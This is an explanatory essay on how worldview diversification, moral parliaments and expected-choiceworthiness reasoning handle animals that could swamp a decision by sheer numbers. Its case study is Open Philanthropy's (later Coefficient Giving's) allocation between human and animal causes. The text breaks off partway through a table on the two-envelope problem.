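# Worldview diversification and moral parliaments as guards against swamping by animal numbers

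## Why expected value directs the budget to the most numerous animals

Worldview diversification means putting substantial resources behind each of several plausible outlooks on how to do good. In a moral parliament, imagined delegates vote or bargain over what to do, and each moral view has delegates in proportion to the decision-maker's confidence in it. Both methods are for people who have to act without knowing which moral view is right. They matter a great deal for choices between humans and animals, because small animals are so numerous that, if each one counts even slightly, an ordinary expected-value calculation can favor helping them over everything else. This is an example of swamping, in which one group's interests dominate a decision because it has so many members, even when each has little weight.

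Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2025), in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, start from a world population of about 10^19 insects. If each has a millionth of an average human's capacity for pleasant and unpleasant experience, and moral concern should be proportional to that capacity, then insects together count for as much as 10^13 humans, more than a thousand times the number alive. They take no stand on whether to accept this conclusion or reject one of the premises.

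The number of animals a dollar can reach matters more to a donor than the number that exist. Lohmar (2025) argues in *The Moral Importance of Low-Welfare Species* that the same resources can benefit far more small animals than humans, especially farmed fish, shrimp and insects. Wild animals are harder to help, but they are so numerous that even work that is unlikely to succeed might do more good per dollar than anything else.

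### Credence, worldview and moral weight

A credence is a degree of belief, from 0 to 1. Someone with a credence of 0.2 in a moral theory thinks there is a one in five chance that it is right.

People can be uncertain about facts or about values, and can have one kind of uncertainty without the other. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) describe Alice, who has £20. She knows that it would pay for a pleasant restaurant meal, or for four bed nets that would protect eight children against malaria for two years. Her uncertainty is moral, because she does not know how strong her obligations to distant strangers are, and so whether she is obliged to give the money away. Choices about animals usually involve both factual and moral uncertainty. For example, a donor may not know whether a shrimp can feel pain, or how much its pain should count against a human's.

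Karnofsky (2016), in *Worldview Diversification*, adds uncertainty about method. Holden Karnofsky co-founded the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025. A donor may doubt that anyone should act on explicit estimates of an animal's importance when so little evidence supports them, and may therefore fall back on conventional priorities. In practice these doubts are hard to separate, so Karnofsky groups them together. A worldview here is a set of contestable moral, factual and methodological beliefs that favors a certain use of resources.

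Moral weight is how much a given animal's welfare counts relative to a human's. Many estimates of it begin from the animal's welfare range, the difference between the best and worst experiences it can have, again relative to a human's. *Welfare Range Estimates*, by the research organization Rethink Priorities, put the median at 0.332 for chickens, 0.031 for shrimp and 0.013 for black soldier flies, adjusted for the probability that each species is sentient. These figures are extremely uncertain, and the researchers call them placeholders. For shrimp, the interval from the 5th to the 95th percentile runs from 0 to 1.149, where 1 is the human range.

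Two further assumptions turn a welfare range into a moral weight. One is that welfare consists entirely of pleasant and unpleasant experience, and the other is that equal amounts of welfare count equally, whoever has them. Even then, 0.332 does not mean that three chickens are worth one person. The figure compares the intensity of experience at a moment, so any comparison of whole lives has to bring in how long they last. (Lohmar defines the range over a lifetime instead, which makes it smaller for short-lived animals.)

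Rethink Priorities illustrates the conversion with a hen moved from a cage to a cage-free barn. Assume that a chicken's welfare range is 10% of a human's, and that a hen's welfare is half as bad as it can be in a cage and a quarter as bad as it can be in a cage-free barn. The move is then worth 25% of 10%, or 0.025 of a healthy human year, for each year of the hen's life, so forty such hen-years equal one healthy human year. Expected value can still favor hens despite this discount, because a dollar can help so many of them.

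### Maximizing expected choiceworthiness

The textbook method for choosing under uncertainty about facts is to multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, add up the results, and pick the option with the highest total. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord extend the method to uncertainty about morality. They call the strength of the reasons for choosing an option its choiceworthiness, and their rule is to maximize expected choiceworthiness (MEC). For an option A and moral theories T₁ to Tₙ:

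EC(A) = Σᵢ C(Tᵢ) × CWᵢ(A)

Here C(Tᵢ) is the agent's credence in theory Tᵢ, and CWᵢ(A) is the choiceworthiness of option A if that theory is true. Under this rule, the agent chooses the option with the largest sum.

*Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty* (Makins, 2025) describes a lottery winner who wants to do right with the money. The winner has a credence of 0.4 in an impartial theory, on which a gift to a malaria charity scores 1,000 and a gift to relatives scores 10. The winner has a credence of 0.6 in a theory that puts family first, on which the charity scores 40 and the relatives 60. The charity's expected choiceworthiness is 0.4 × 1,000 + 0.6 × 40 = 424, and the relatives' is 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 60 = 40. Maximizing expected choiceworthiness therefore sends the money to the charity, although the winner thinks it more likely than not that family comes first.

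MacAskill and his co-authors defend treating moral doubt this way by arguing that the subject matter of a belief does not normally change how one should act on it. For example, someone who has not worked out the thousandth digit of π should pay up to ten cents for a bet that returns a dollar if the digit is a 7, even though the digit is mathematically necessary. They see no reason to make an exception for moral propositions.

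Another argument for maximizing expected choiceworthiness (MEC) is that following only the most likely moral theory can be reckless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* gives the example of a person with 49% credence that the members of some animal species have moral standing. This person can do something that would very slightly benefit a human and massively harm those animals. Following only the most likely theory would permit it. MEC would not, because it considers how much is at stake as well as how likely each theory is.

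According to Makins, this sensitivity to stakes is inseparable from the problem of swamping. If a theory assigns large enough differences in value to the options, it will outweigh the other theories even when the agent is almost certain that it is false. Makins's point applies to any theory with very large differences in value, whatever their source. Animal numbers are an unusually concrete source, because people have tried to count the animals that a dollar helps.

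### Hens against malaria nets

In 2016, Karnofsky compared the Against Malaria Foundation, which supplies insecticide-treated nets, with campaigns that press companies to stop using eggs from caged hens. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, estimated that the foundation prevented the loss of one year of human life for about every $100. Open Philanthropy estimated that the campaigns spared over 200 hens from cages per dollar. Karnofsky supposed that this made two years of each hen's life 25% better, so a dollar bought 200 × 2 × 0.25 = 100 hen-life-years, at $0.01 each.

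So a year of life cost 10,000 times as much for a human as for a hen. If the two years matter equally, the campaigns did 10,000 times as much good per dollar as the nets. If a human year matters ten times as much, they did 1,000 times as much good, and if it matters a hundred times as much, they did 100 times as much. The nets did more good per dollar only if a human year is worth more than about 10,000 hen-years. Karnofsky thought the true ratio was unlikely to fall in the narrow range where the two programs do roughly equal good, so one is probably far better than the other, and the donor does not know which.

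Uncertainty about which worldview is right is not enough to justify funding the nets. Karnofsky observed that if one worldview seems 10,000 times better than the rest, even a 1–10% chance that it is right favors spending by its standards. The argument assumes risk neutrality, meaning that the donor cares only about the expected amount of good and does not mind a high chance of doing none. Investors diversify because bankruptcy is especially bad for them, but Karnofsky saw no equivalent for a philanthropist who backs the wrong cause.

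In January 2018 Open Philanthropy put credences into the calculation explicitly. It set an animal-inclusive view, on which most relevant fish, birds and mammals have at least 1% of the moral weight of a human, against a human-centric view, on which they have none. Someone split evenly between the two, with the weight of a chicken set at 1% on the first view, gives chickens an expected moral weight of

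0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5%

One human then counts as much as 200 chickens. Other things equal, a grant that helps 1,000 humans is better than one that helps 100,000 chickens but worse than one that helps 300,000. Even with a weight of 0.5%, the cost ratio of 10,000 in the 2016 figures would make the hen campaigns 50 times as good as the nets. Credence in the animal-inclusive view would have to drop from 50% to 1% before the two were equal. Open Philanthropy concluded that judging every grant by one common measure would probably lead it to put nearly all its money behind a single worldview.

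These figures are historical, and the ones for hens have fallen considerably. Rethink Priorities' *Corporate campaigns affect 9 to 120 years of chicken life per dollar* (2019) gave the range in its title for campaigns from 2005 to 2018. Animal Charity Evaluators' *The Humane League* (2025) estimated that the group's work to hold companies to their cage-free pledges helped roughly 11 hens per dollar, and called the estimate highly uncertain. For humans, GiveWell's *Announcing Our Largest Grant to Date* (2026) reported a $276 million grant to the Against Malaria Foundation, which GiveWell expects to avert about 67,000 deaths at around $4,100 per death.

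As a rough update, if each averted death adds 60 years of life, a human life-year costs about $70. At eleven hens per dollar and Karnofsky's assumed benefit to each hen, a dollar buys 5.5 hen-life-years, at about $0.18 each. The cost ratio is then a little under 400, down from 10,000. The comparison is loose, since holding companies to old pledges is different work from winning new ones. At an expected moral weight of 0.5%, the campaigns would now be only about twice as good as the nets, a difference well within the error of the estimates. With the median welfare range of 0.332 as the weight, they would be more than a hundred times as good.

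Shrimp programs can reach far more animals per dollar than hen programs. Animal Charity Evaluators' *Shrimp Welfare Project* (2025) estimates that a humane slaughter program spares 10,000 shrimp a worse death per dollar, about 900 times the number of hens a dollar helps. The benefit to each shrimp is brief, because the program changes only how it dies, and the estimate is very uncertain. Vasco Grilo's *Cost-effectiveness of Shrimp Welfare Project's Humane Slaughter Initiative* (October 2024) put the same program at 139 times the cost-effectiveness of cage-free campaigns and 64,300 times that of GiveWell's top charities, though he later revised the calculation. This is one person's rough estimate, but a donor who took it at face value and followed MEC (maximizing expected choiceworthiness) would have no reason to fund work for hens, let alone humans.

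### The three-view example

An invented example makes the methods easier to compare. A donor can spend a budget on malaria nets, hen campaigns and shrimp welfare. The donor divides their credence among three views: a human-centric view, on which only humans count; a hen-inclusive view, on which humans and hens count; and a shrimp-inclusive view, on which humans, hens and shrimp all count. The table gives the value of a dollar on each view.

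| Worldview | Credence | Malaria nets | Hen campaigns | Shrimp welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-centric | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Hen-inclusive | 0.3 | 1 | 100 | 0 |
| Shrimp-inclusive | 0.2 | 1 | 100 | 5,000 |
| **Expected choiceworthiness** | | **1** | **50** | **1,000** |

The numbers are made up for easy arithmetic. A dollar spent on nets is worth 1 on all three views, which fixes a common unit. A different choice of unit can change the winner. Returns are constant, so the last dollar in each program does as much good as the first.

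The bottom row follows from the formula:

- Malaria nets: 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 1 = 1
- Hen campaigns: 0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 50
- Shrimp welfare: 0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 5,000 = 1,000

Under MEC, shrimp welfare gets the whole budget. A dollar spent on it has 20 times the expected value of a dollar spent on hens and 1,000 times that of a dollar spent on bed nets. Because returns are constant, these ratios stay the same however much the donor spends. The donor therefore spends nothing on the human-centric view's priorities, despite having as much credence in that view as in the other two combined and thinking it 80% likely that shrimp welfare is worth nothing.

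Modest changes in credence do not change the result. If the donor shifts credence from the shrimp-inclusive view to the hen-inclusive one, hen campaigns stay at 50, and shrimp welfare stays ahead until credence in the shrimp-inclusive view falls below 1%. Compared with the nets alone, shrimp welfare stays ahead until that credence falls below one in 5,000. At that point swamping becomes what philosophers call fanaticism, in which a view with tiny credence determines the choice because the stakes would be enormous if it were true. The donor's credence of 0.2 is far above that level and makes the shrimp-inclusive view a serious contender, but the whole budget goes to shrimp welfare even though this view has the least support of the three.

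A guard against swamping would keep the size of a worldview's values from determining how much money it receives. If every number in the shrimp-inclusive row were multiplied by ten, the expected value of a dollar for shrimp welfare under MEC would rise from 1,000 to 10,000. With a guard in place, the worldview's influence would stay the same and would depend on the donor's credence in it. People disagree about whether a donor should want such a guard or simply follow the expected value calculation, but those who want one can choose from three families of methods. In the first, the funder divides the budget into fixed shares and spends each by the standards of a single worldview. The second keeps the credence-weighted sum but first rescales the theories, so that none gets more influence merely because its numbers are bigger. In the third, representatives of the worldviews vote on the options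 or bargain over them, and no sum is used.

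## How Open Philanthropy divides money among worldviews

Open Philanthropy explained its version of the fixed-share method in January 2018. It called the shares "buckets" and planned for most of them to each be assigned to a worldview. It called the plan tentative and expected to keep revising the shares until its giving peaked, which it thought could take ten years or more. Staff would recommend the shares, but the funders behind Good Ventures, the foundation that supplied the money, would make the final decision.

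### Defining the worldviews

Open Philanthropy based its list of worldviews on two disagreements. One is over animals, and separates the animal-inclusive view from the human-centric view. The animal-inclusive view gives at least 1% of a human's moral weight to members of most species that a funder sees good opportunities to help cheaply. Open Philanthropy admitted that the division is crude, since two people can agree about cows and disagree about chickens. But it thought that most people fall into one camp or the other, and that the two camps recommend radically different spending. Someone can take the human-centric view without having a theory of animal minds, for example because they distrust numerical estimates of moral weight or think that people have special obligations to other humans.

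The other disagreement is over the distant future. Long-termists think the best grants are those that most improve the chances of civilization going well over many generations. They give creating a person with a good life at least 1% of the weight they give to raising an existing person from low to high well-being, and they are comfortable with speculative arguments about the far future. Near-termists think a grant should do good that someone could in principle observe within about 50 years. A looser version of this view counts future generations but caps the benefit at 10 to 100 times the number of people alive today.

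Combining the two disagreements gives four worldviews. Open Philanthropy merged the two long-termist ones because it thought a single measure, the odds of an enlightened and resilient future civilization, served both well enough. That left a long-termist worldview, a near-termist human-centric one and a near-termist animal-inclusive one. The moral weight of animals therefore affected only how Open Philanthropy divided the near-term money.

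### Setting the shares

The simplest division would give every worldview the same amount. Open Philanthropy called an even split between the human-centric and animal-inclusive views "blunt and unprincipled" and used it only as a starting point. It proposed adjusting the shares for credence, the total value at stake, and hypothetical agreements between the worldviews.

A person's credence in a worldview is roughly the probability that they would endorse it after long reflection. If credence alone determined the split, a worldview with a credence of 0.3 would get 30% of the money. Interested staff would each write down their credences and preferred budgets, then discuss where they differed.

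The adjustment for total value at stake gives more money to worldviews with higher stakes. Suppose a funder has a credence of 80% in worldview A and 20% in worldview B, but B's best grants would do 1,000 times as much good if B is right as A's best grants would if A is right. Dividing the money by credence alone gives B 20%. Maximizing expected choiceworthiness (MEC) gives B everything, because 0.2 × 1,000 = 200 is more than 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. Open Philanthropy expected to choose a split between these two, partly because it was unsure whether anyone can compare the good done under A with the good done under B.

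This compromise weakens the guard against swamping because a worldview on which more is at stake gets more money, although less than it would under MEC. How much protection remains depends on where the funder settles between the two approaches, which Open Philanthropy did not specify.

The remaining adjustment treats the worldviews as agents with different goals who can make deals. In Open Philanthropy's example, the long-termist and near-termist agents negotiate a deal that depends on the risk that civilization permanently collapses in the next 100 years. The long-termist buckets get extra money if the risk seems to be above some level X, and the near-termist buckets get extra money if it seems to be below some level Y. For some values of X and Y, both agents should expect to gain, because the long-termist has more money when it is most useful and the near-termist gets extra money in return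 when the risk seems low.

A fairness agreement is a hypothetical deal that the agents would have made before anyone knew which causes would turn out to be important, neglected and tractable. The funder considers what they would have agreed to and sets the shares as if that agreement were binding. The long-termist buckets grow if the risks of a global catastrophe turn out to be larger than people would have guessed in advance, and shrink if the risks turn out to be smaller.

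The same reasoning could enlarge the animal bucket. Someone with an animal-inclusive view might have been surprised to learn that a dollar could spare 200 hens from cages, and under a fairness agreement, that view would then get a larger share. The share would depend on how the opportunities compared with what that person expected, so multiplying all the view's values by ten would not change it. In this form, fairness agreements guard against swamping better than the adjustment for value at stake does. However, Open Philanthropy also suggested using a fairness agreement to account for the value at stake, which would make the size of the values matter again.

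Open Philanthropy listed several ways to work out the terms and did not choose among them. One was minimax relative concession, a rule from bargaining theory that minimizes the largest fraction of possible gains that any party gives up. Another was variance normalization, which rescales each theory's values to the same spread. A funder could also compensate for what other donors do. If two worldviews are equally appealing but 99% of the world's philanthropy follows one, the funder would give more to the other.

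### The 10% for straightforward charity and the majority for the long term

Some of the buckets were not tied to any worldview. Open Philanthropy expected to recommend at least $50 million a year each for scientific research and policy work, for about five years or more, mainly to build expertise useful across causes. It also planned a bucket for "straightforward charity", meaning grants that help people in ways a funder can estimate without exotic or speculative claims. In practice this meant following GiveWell's recommendations.

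Open Philanthropy's working figure for straightforward charity was a minimum of 10% of all available capital, counting money from the other buckets. If those buckets already sent 6% of the capital to such charities, Open Philanthropy would add 4%, and if they sent 12%, it would add nothing. The 10% was meant to show a serious and costly commitment to this kind of giving, and spending more would not serve that purpose any further. Open Philanthropy chose the figure by judgment. Less than 1% seemed clearly too small, and more than 50% seemed clearly too large if other grants could do far more good. Board members agreed that the bucket was important, but for different reasons.

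Open Philanthropy then divided the 10% in half. One half was 5% of each year's giving, so that some money would go to straightforward charity every year. The other was 5% of total capital, to spend whenever it would do the most good. GiveWell could choose to spend this second half over anything from five years to more than fifty, and it chose a pace near the fast end. After some adjustments, GiveWell's top charities were allocated $75 million for 2017.

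Long-term causes were likely to get more than half of all capital, because Open Philanthropy expected them to do well on both adjustments to credence. The potential value of future generations is enormous, and the opportunities to reduce catastrophic risks seemed surprisingly good and largely neglected by other donors. Giving at least half of the capital to the long term and a tenth to straightforward charity would leave at most 40% for farm animals, criminal justice reform and everything else. Open Philanthropy gave no percentage for farm animals. It expected to recommend a substantial allocation, no smaller than its current commitment, and left open whether the amount would grow.

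### Spending each bucket by its own standard

Before 2018, Open Philanthropy decided whether to make a grant or save the money by asking whether the grant would do more good than the last dollar it expected to spend on anything. With buckets, it would compare a grant only with the last dollar from the same bucket. A grant for hens would compete with other grants for animals, now or later, so staff could approve it without deciding how many hens are worth one human.

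Budgets would also change slowly. Specialists would choose grants in their own area within a fairly stable annual budget. If the ideal budget for a cause changed, Open Philanthropy would move toward the new figure over several years, especially when making a cut.

In the three-view example, suppose the donor has $100 and divides it among the buckets by credence alone. The human-centric bucket gets $50 for malaria nets, the hen-inclusive bucket gets $30 for hen campaigns, and the shrimp-inclusive bucket gets $20 for shrimp welfare. The table compares this with other ways to divide the money.

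| Method | Nets | Hens | Shrimp | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEC | $0 | $0 | $100 | 100,000 |
| Three buckets, by credence | $50 | $30 | $20 | 21,550 |
| Halfway between MEC and the three buckets | $25 | $15 | $60 | 60,775 |
| Two buckets, human-centric and animal-inclusive | $50 | $0 | $50 | 50,050 |

With three buckets, the donor gives up 78% of the expected choiceworthiness that MEC would achieve, but higher claimed stakes under one worldview can't draw money away from another. The halfway division is one way to account for the value at stake, and it triples the money for shrimp.

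The last row of the table shows that swamping can still happen within a bucket. Here the donor combines the hen-inclusive and shrimp-inclusive views into one animal-inclusive bucket and applies MEC inside it. The hen-inclusive view has 60% of the credence in that bucket and the shrimp-inclusive view has 40%. A dollar for shrimp then has an expected value of 0.4 × 5,000 = 2,000, against 100 for hens, so the whole $50 goes to shrimp. Open Philanthropy's own animal-inclusive view is a single bucket, defined by fish, birds and mammals, and the definition does not specify how to treat shrimp and insects. A funder who wants to protect funding for hens from being swamped by shrimp, as well as funding for humans from being swamped by hens, has to put hens and shrimp in separate buckets.

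### How the procedure changed between 2016 and 2025

Open Philanthropy was already practicing worldview diversification in 2016, but without giving each worldview a set share of its money. Karnofsky wrote that it had not worked out much detail about how to diversify. It funded each cause until returns began to diminish strongly or the money could clearly do more good elsewhere. For causes like farm animal welfare, he thought returns would start to diminish strongly somewhere above tens of millions of dollars a year. He guessed that beyond that point, ten times as much money would accomplish only about twice as much.

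The standards for individual grants were loose too. Staff roughly compared grants with giving cash directly to poor people. When they couldn't make that comparison, they asked whether a grant would substantially strengthen the community of people working on the cause. They accepted "reasonably strong" grants in especially promising or neglected causes and looked for "very strong" ones elsewhere. Karnofsky considered this approach far from ideal, but it was easy to carry out because Open Philanthropy had enough money for every grant that met the standard.

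This approach works only while money is plentiful and returns diminish. In the three-view example returns are constant, so the donor would never switch from funding shrimp to funding hens. The 2018 buckets work even then, because their shares do not depend on how quickly returns fall.

Open Philanthropy was slow to decide how much money each bucket should get. A year after the January 2018 post, Karnofsky wrote in *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019* that the post still described the organization's views on the main difficulties. For the time being, it was keeping budgets at about their existing levels and holding more money in reserve while it tried to become more confident in its priorities.

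After the renaming in November 2025, Coefficient Giving published a new explainer based partly on the 2016 post. Coefficient Giving's explainer lists four worldviews:

- Global Health and Wellbeing, which generally favors measurable gains in well-being, often for some of the world's poorest people
- Global Catastrophic Risk, which focuses on preventing unlikely but extreme disasters
- Scientific and Technological Progress, which favors improvements in discovery and innovation that build on each other
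- Animal-Inclusive, which extends moral concern to animals other than humans

Scientific research, a practical bucket in 2018, had thus become part of a worldview. Coefficient Giving says it has no precise formula and generally allocates money by how credible or well-supported each worldview seems overall. The explainer does not mention fairness agreements, extra money for worldviews with more at stake, or a threshold for straightforward charity. The approach it describes is therefore closest to the table's row for three buckets, though without the numbers. Coefficient Giving accepts that this approach will not maximize impact by any single standard. It recommends the approach for large budgets, and thinks smaller donors, or donors with more conviction, can reasonably concentrate on one area.

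Coefficient Giving's more recent *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) describes a practice that is harder to reconcile with separate buckets. Alexander Berger writes there that the organization has tried to equalize marginal returns "within and sometimes across cause areas." Equalizing returns across areas means moving money until an extra dollar would do about as much good in any fund, which requires a common measure. If Coefficient Giving applied one to humans and animals, money would flow to animals until their advantage disappeared, which the 2018 buckets were supposed to prevent. But Berger also writes of budget trade-offs "across worldviews and funds", so the organization evidently still makes some decisions between worldviews.

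### How much has gone to farm animals

In *Open Phil Should Allocate Most Neartermist Funding to Animal Welfare*, Ariel Simnegar (2023) compiled Open Philanthropy's grants and found that animal welfare had received an average of 17% of its near-term funding each year. Animal welfare's share of total giving was smaller, because the total also includes long-term causes. If those had received half of all the money, for example, animal welfare would have received 8.5% of the total.

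Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion in 2025, over 50% more than in 2024, and over $200 million of it came from donors other than Good Ventures. According to BusinessDay's *The money is changing. Africa's institutions should be ready for it*, Berger expects giving to grow by half in both 2026 and 2027. That would bring it to about $1.5 billion and then over $2.2 billion.

Berger writes in his letter that the farm animal program has improved the lives of over 3 billion animals, mostly by getting companies to commit to better conditions in their supply chains, but he doesn't give its budget. One recent commitment was the $7 million that Coefficient Giving offered in early 2026 for research and prototypes to make the capture and slaughter of fish more humane.

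Open Philanthropy's public grants database is a poor basis for estimating the share of its funding that went to animals after 2023. Berger (2025), in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, warned that the database was increasingly inaccurate because it generally left out money from donors other than Good Ventures. Those donors supplied about 15% of the funds the organization raised or directed in 2024. A commenter on *Historical EA funding data* (2025), a compilation of grants by funders in the effective altruism movement, thought the database might be missing as much as half of the 2025 spending on global catastrophic risks. A gap like that would make total spending look too small and the share for animals too large.

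The compilation covers other funders as well as Open Philanthropy. Another commenter used it to calculate that animal welfare funding fell by 23% after inflation between 2022 and 2024, compared with 9% for global health and 13% for long-term causes. These figures also come from incomplete data, and after the compiler added more funders, the data no longer supported the apparent decline in overall giving.

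Berger also said that more of the money now comes from donors who have their own preferences about causes, and that the organization cannot move this money freely between causes. As a result, the division among causes reflects what the leadership would recommend without constraints less than it used to, and the size of each bucket now depends partly on what donors want to fund.

Lewis Bollard, who leads Coefficient Giving's farm animal program, reports in *The AI Windfall* (2026) that people who recently became rich from AI had given tens of millions of dollars to help farmed animals by August 2026, and that many planned to give much more. If Coefficient Giving compensated for other donors as the 2018 post suggested, this money would be a reason to reduce its own animal bucket.

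The record for straightforward charity is clearer. In 2018, Open Philanthropy gave about $70 million to GiveWell's top charities and related grants. Its other grants came to well over $100 million, so the $70 million could have been as much as 40% of the year's giving. In 2024, it directed $87 million to GiveWell's recommended charities. GiveWell reports that Coefficient Giving has set aside $175 million for 2026, roughly 12% of the $1.5 billion or so it would give that year if its giving grew as expected. That share is close to the 10% in the 2018 plan, but the plan's figure was a share of all capital rather than of one year's giving.

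### Simnegar's criticism and Open Philanthropy's reply

Simnegar argued that Open Philanthropy should raise the animal share of its near-term funding over several years until it approached a majority. In 2021, Open Philanthropy had given Rethink Priorities $315,500 to help fund research on moral weights, partly to inform worldview diversification. Simnegar combined the resulting weights with an analysis of cage-free campaigns and concluded that the average campaign was about 1,000 times as cost-effective as GiveWell's top charities. Even if the next dollar did only a tenth as much good as the average one, campaigns would still be 100 times as cost-effective.

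Simnegar argued that avoiding this conclusion requires discounting animal welfare by a factor of about 1,000. Someone could reach that factor by valuing a unit of human welfare ten times as much as a unit of animal welfare and also thinking that pleasure and pain make up only 1% of human welfare. Simnegar found such views hard to believe, because people who suffer severely often care about relief more than almost anything else. In one study, patients with chronic muscle and joint pain would accept a one in five chance of death in exchange for a cure.

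Simnegar also expected the objection that worldview diversification rules out giving a majority of funding to a controversial cause, and pointed out that Open Philanthropy had given most of its long-term funding to reducing risks from AI in 2017, 2019 and 2021. On diminishing returns, Simnegar argued that a gradual increase in funding would give the field time to grow, and that large new projects could still be far more cost-effective than the human alternatives even if they were ten times less cost-effective than the hen campaigns.

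Emily Oehlsen, who then led Open Philanthropy's global health and well-being grantmaking, replied in the comments. She wrote that Open Philanthropy had not focused on comparing animal grants with human ones directly. Each area had its own rough bar for funding, and something like worldview diversification determined how much each received. She was unsure whether this was right or whether Open Philanthropy should try to equalize returns between the two. (In Oehlsen (2024), in *Philanthropic Cause Prioritization*, she presents equalizing marginal returns as one of the main frameworks for the global health and well-being portfolio.)

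She also disputed the size of the gap. Open Philanthropy's estimates put the best remaining opportunities for animals and for humans within a factor of ten of each other, which she considered well within the margin of error. There were several reasons for the difference:

- Open Philanthropy thought that the next dollar for farm animals did about a fifth as much good as the average in Rethink Priorities' 2019 estimate for corporate campaigns. The figure of 200 hens per dollar came from a quick calculation in 2016, and funders had since taken many of the best opportunities.
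- It used lower moral weights than Rethink Priorities, based partly on earlier work by its own researcher Luke Muehlhauser.
- It assumed a much narrower welfare range than the calculation by Vasco Grilo that Simnegar relied on.

According to Oehlsen, Simnegar's factor of 1,000 implies that moving hens to better conditions for 0.85 hen-years is worth a year of human life. With the hen figures given earlier (a welfare range of 0.332 and an improvement of 25% of that range), it takes about twelve hen-years to equal one healthy human year. So Simnegar's result depends on more than the published welfare ranges, and the factor of 1,000 looks too high.

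A smaller gap would not by itself justify the 17%, though. If animal grants are ten times as good as human ones, then under MEC, money still goes to animals until the returns on those grants have fallen tenfold. Karnofsky also thought in 2016 that the two kinds of grant were unlikely to be about equally good, a point Simnegar raised in response to Oehlsen. The defense of the 17% therefore depends mainly on keeping the money in separate buckets. Under that procedure, 17% could be reasonable if it reflected Open Philanthropy's credence in the animal-inclusive view, adjusted for stakes and agreements. But without published credences, outsiders cannot check whether it does.

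Simnegar had asked how much weight Open Philanthropy gave to pleasure and pain, how much more it valued a human's welfare than an equal amount of an animal's, and what would change its priorities. Oehlsen declined to give precise numbers because they were uncertain and she did not want people to read too much into them. She said that if Open Philanthropy became confident both that it should equalize returns and that the gap was large, it would probably change its allocation after giving its program staff plenty of notice.

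## Whether doubt about animal sentience can be split into shares

Two donors can hold the human-centric view for different reasons. One thinks people have special obligations to other people, whatever shrimp feel. The other would help shrimp if they could feel, but thinks they can't. Giving each view a fixed share of the budget is a natural way to settle a conflict of values, but it is less clear that this makes sense for doubt about a fact.

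### Expected value as the accepted treatment of factual doubt

A health charity that is 20% sure a new drug works can multiply the drug's benefit by 0.2 and compare the result with its other options. It doesn't set aside 80% of its budget to spend as if the drug were useless. By the same reasoning, it looks like a mistake to set aside a share of the budget for the view that shrimp are not sentient.

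Suppose the donor in the three-view example accepts a single moral theory, on which pain and pleasure count equally whoever feels them. The three views then differ only about which animals can feel. Dividing the money by credence still gives up 78% of the expected good, as measured by the only values the donor holds. The donor could defend that loss if the views had different values, because the money for nets would then serve values that might be the right ones.

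Karnofsky accepted much of this objection in the 2018 post he wrote for Open Philanthropy. In a footnote, he said he saw little place for a human-centric view based on confidence that animals are not conscious. He was convinced that no existing evidence could justify high confidence in that belief, and he thought the uncertainty should be handled with an ordinary expected-value calculation.

This affects how many buckets a donor needs. If the hen-inclusive and shrimp-inclusive views share a moral theory and disagree only about whether shrimp feel anything, they belong in one bucket, and all of that bucket's money goes to shrimp, as in the two-bucket division above. If the human-centric view also rests only on doubt about sentience, all three views belong in one bucket and the whole budget goes to shrimp.

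Open Philanthropy considered treating worldviews partly as agents that make deals and partly as beliefs with probabilities. It was unsure how far each approach applied, and did not sort every disagreement under one or the other.

### Why the doubts are hard to separate

One reply to the objection is that doubt about sentience is mixed with doubt about what kind of experience matters. Luke Muehlhauser's report for Open Philanthropy on which beings matter morally gave probabilities that various species have "consciousness of a sort I intuitively morally care about." Such a probability combines a guess about what happens inside a fish with a judgment about whether it matters. Muehlhauser describes spraining an ankle during a soccer game and noticing the pain only five seconds later. If an injured fish only ever has whatever was going on in those five seconds, he is not sure he cares about it.

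Some people argue that the physical facts do not determine which states count as suffering, so drawing the line is partly a choice of values. This is more plausible for insects than for chickens, whose brains are more like human ones. But the argument supports separate shares only for the moral part of the doubt. A donor can still estimate how likely a fish is to have the kind of experience that a particular moral view values, and use that probability within that view's share.

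Another reply is based on distrust of the estimates themselves. Muehlhauser was not comfortable publishing even his roughest guesses at relative moral weights, and ignorance was one of the main inputs to his probabilities of consciousness. Some people think that numbers like these should not direct large sums of money. Someone calculating expected value would assign a probability to their objection and include it in the calculation. Open Philanthropy thought this begged the question, because it uses the disputed method to settle the dispute. It called the two views "practically incommensurable", meaning that there is no reasonable way in practice to measure them in common units.

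Distrust can also be handled without a separate bucket. Rethink Priorities' *The risks and rewards of prioritizing animals of uncertain sentience* describes a Bayesian alternative, in which weak evidence moves an estimate only a little from the prior, the estimate someone held before seeing the evidence. This would make extreme estimates for shrimp more modest. But the skeptic and the enthusiast would disagree about the prior, and a skeptic who gave even a few percent probability to shrimp having substantial weight could still find that the number of shrimp decided the result.

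### The two-envelope problem

Even a donor who is happy to calculate expected values has to choose a unit. The difficulty resembles a puzzle about money. One envelope contains twice as much as another, and a player picks one without looking inside. Call the amount in it X. The other envelope seems equally likely to contain half of X or twice X, so its expected value is

0.5 × 0.5X + 0.5 × 2X = 1.25X

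and the player should swap. But the same argument would then tell the player to swap back. The mistake is that X stands for different amounts in the two cases. If the envelopes contain $10 and $20, swapping is equally likely to gain $10 or lose $10, so there is no reason to do it.

Open Philanthropy described two ways to compare humans and chickens that give opposite results. Method A measures everything in improved human lives, as in the calculation that gave chickens an expected weight of 0.5%. A donor with more than 10% credence in the animal-inclusive view then values a chicken at more than 0.1% of a human, which is enough to direct a great deal of money to animals.

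Method B measures everything in improved chicken lives. A human life is worth at most 100 of these on the animal-inclusive view, but an astronomical number on the human-centric view. A credence above 10% in the human-centric view therefore has nearly the same effect as being certain of it.

Suppose a donor has a credence of 0.5 in each view. A chicken is worth 1% of a human on the animal-inclusive view and a millionth of a human on the human-centric view. (If it were worth exactly zero, Method B would make humans infinitely valuable.)

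| | Animal-inclusive | Human-centric | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method A: a chicken, if a human is worth 1 | 0.01 | 0.000001 | about 0.005 |
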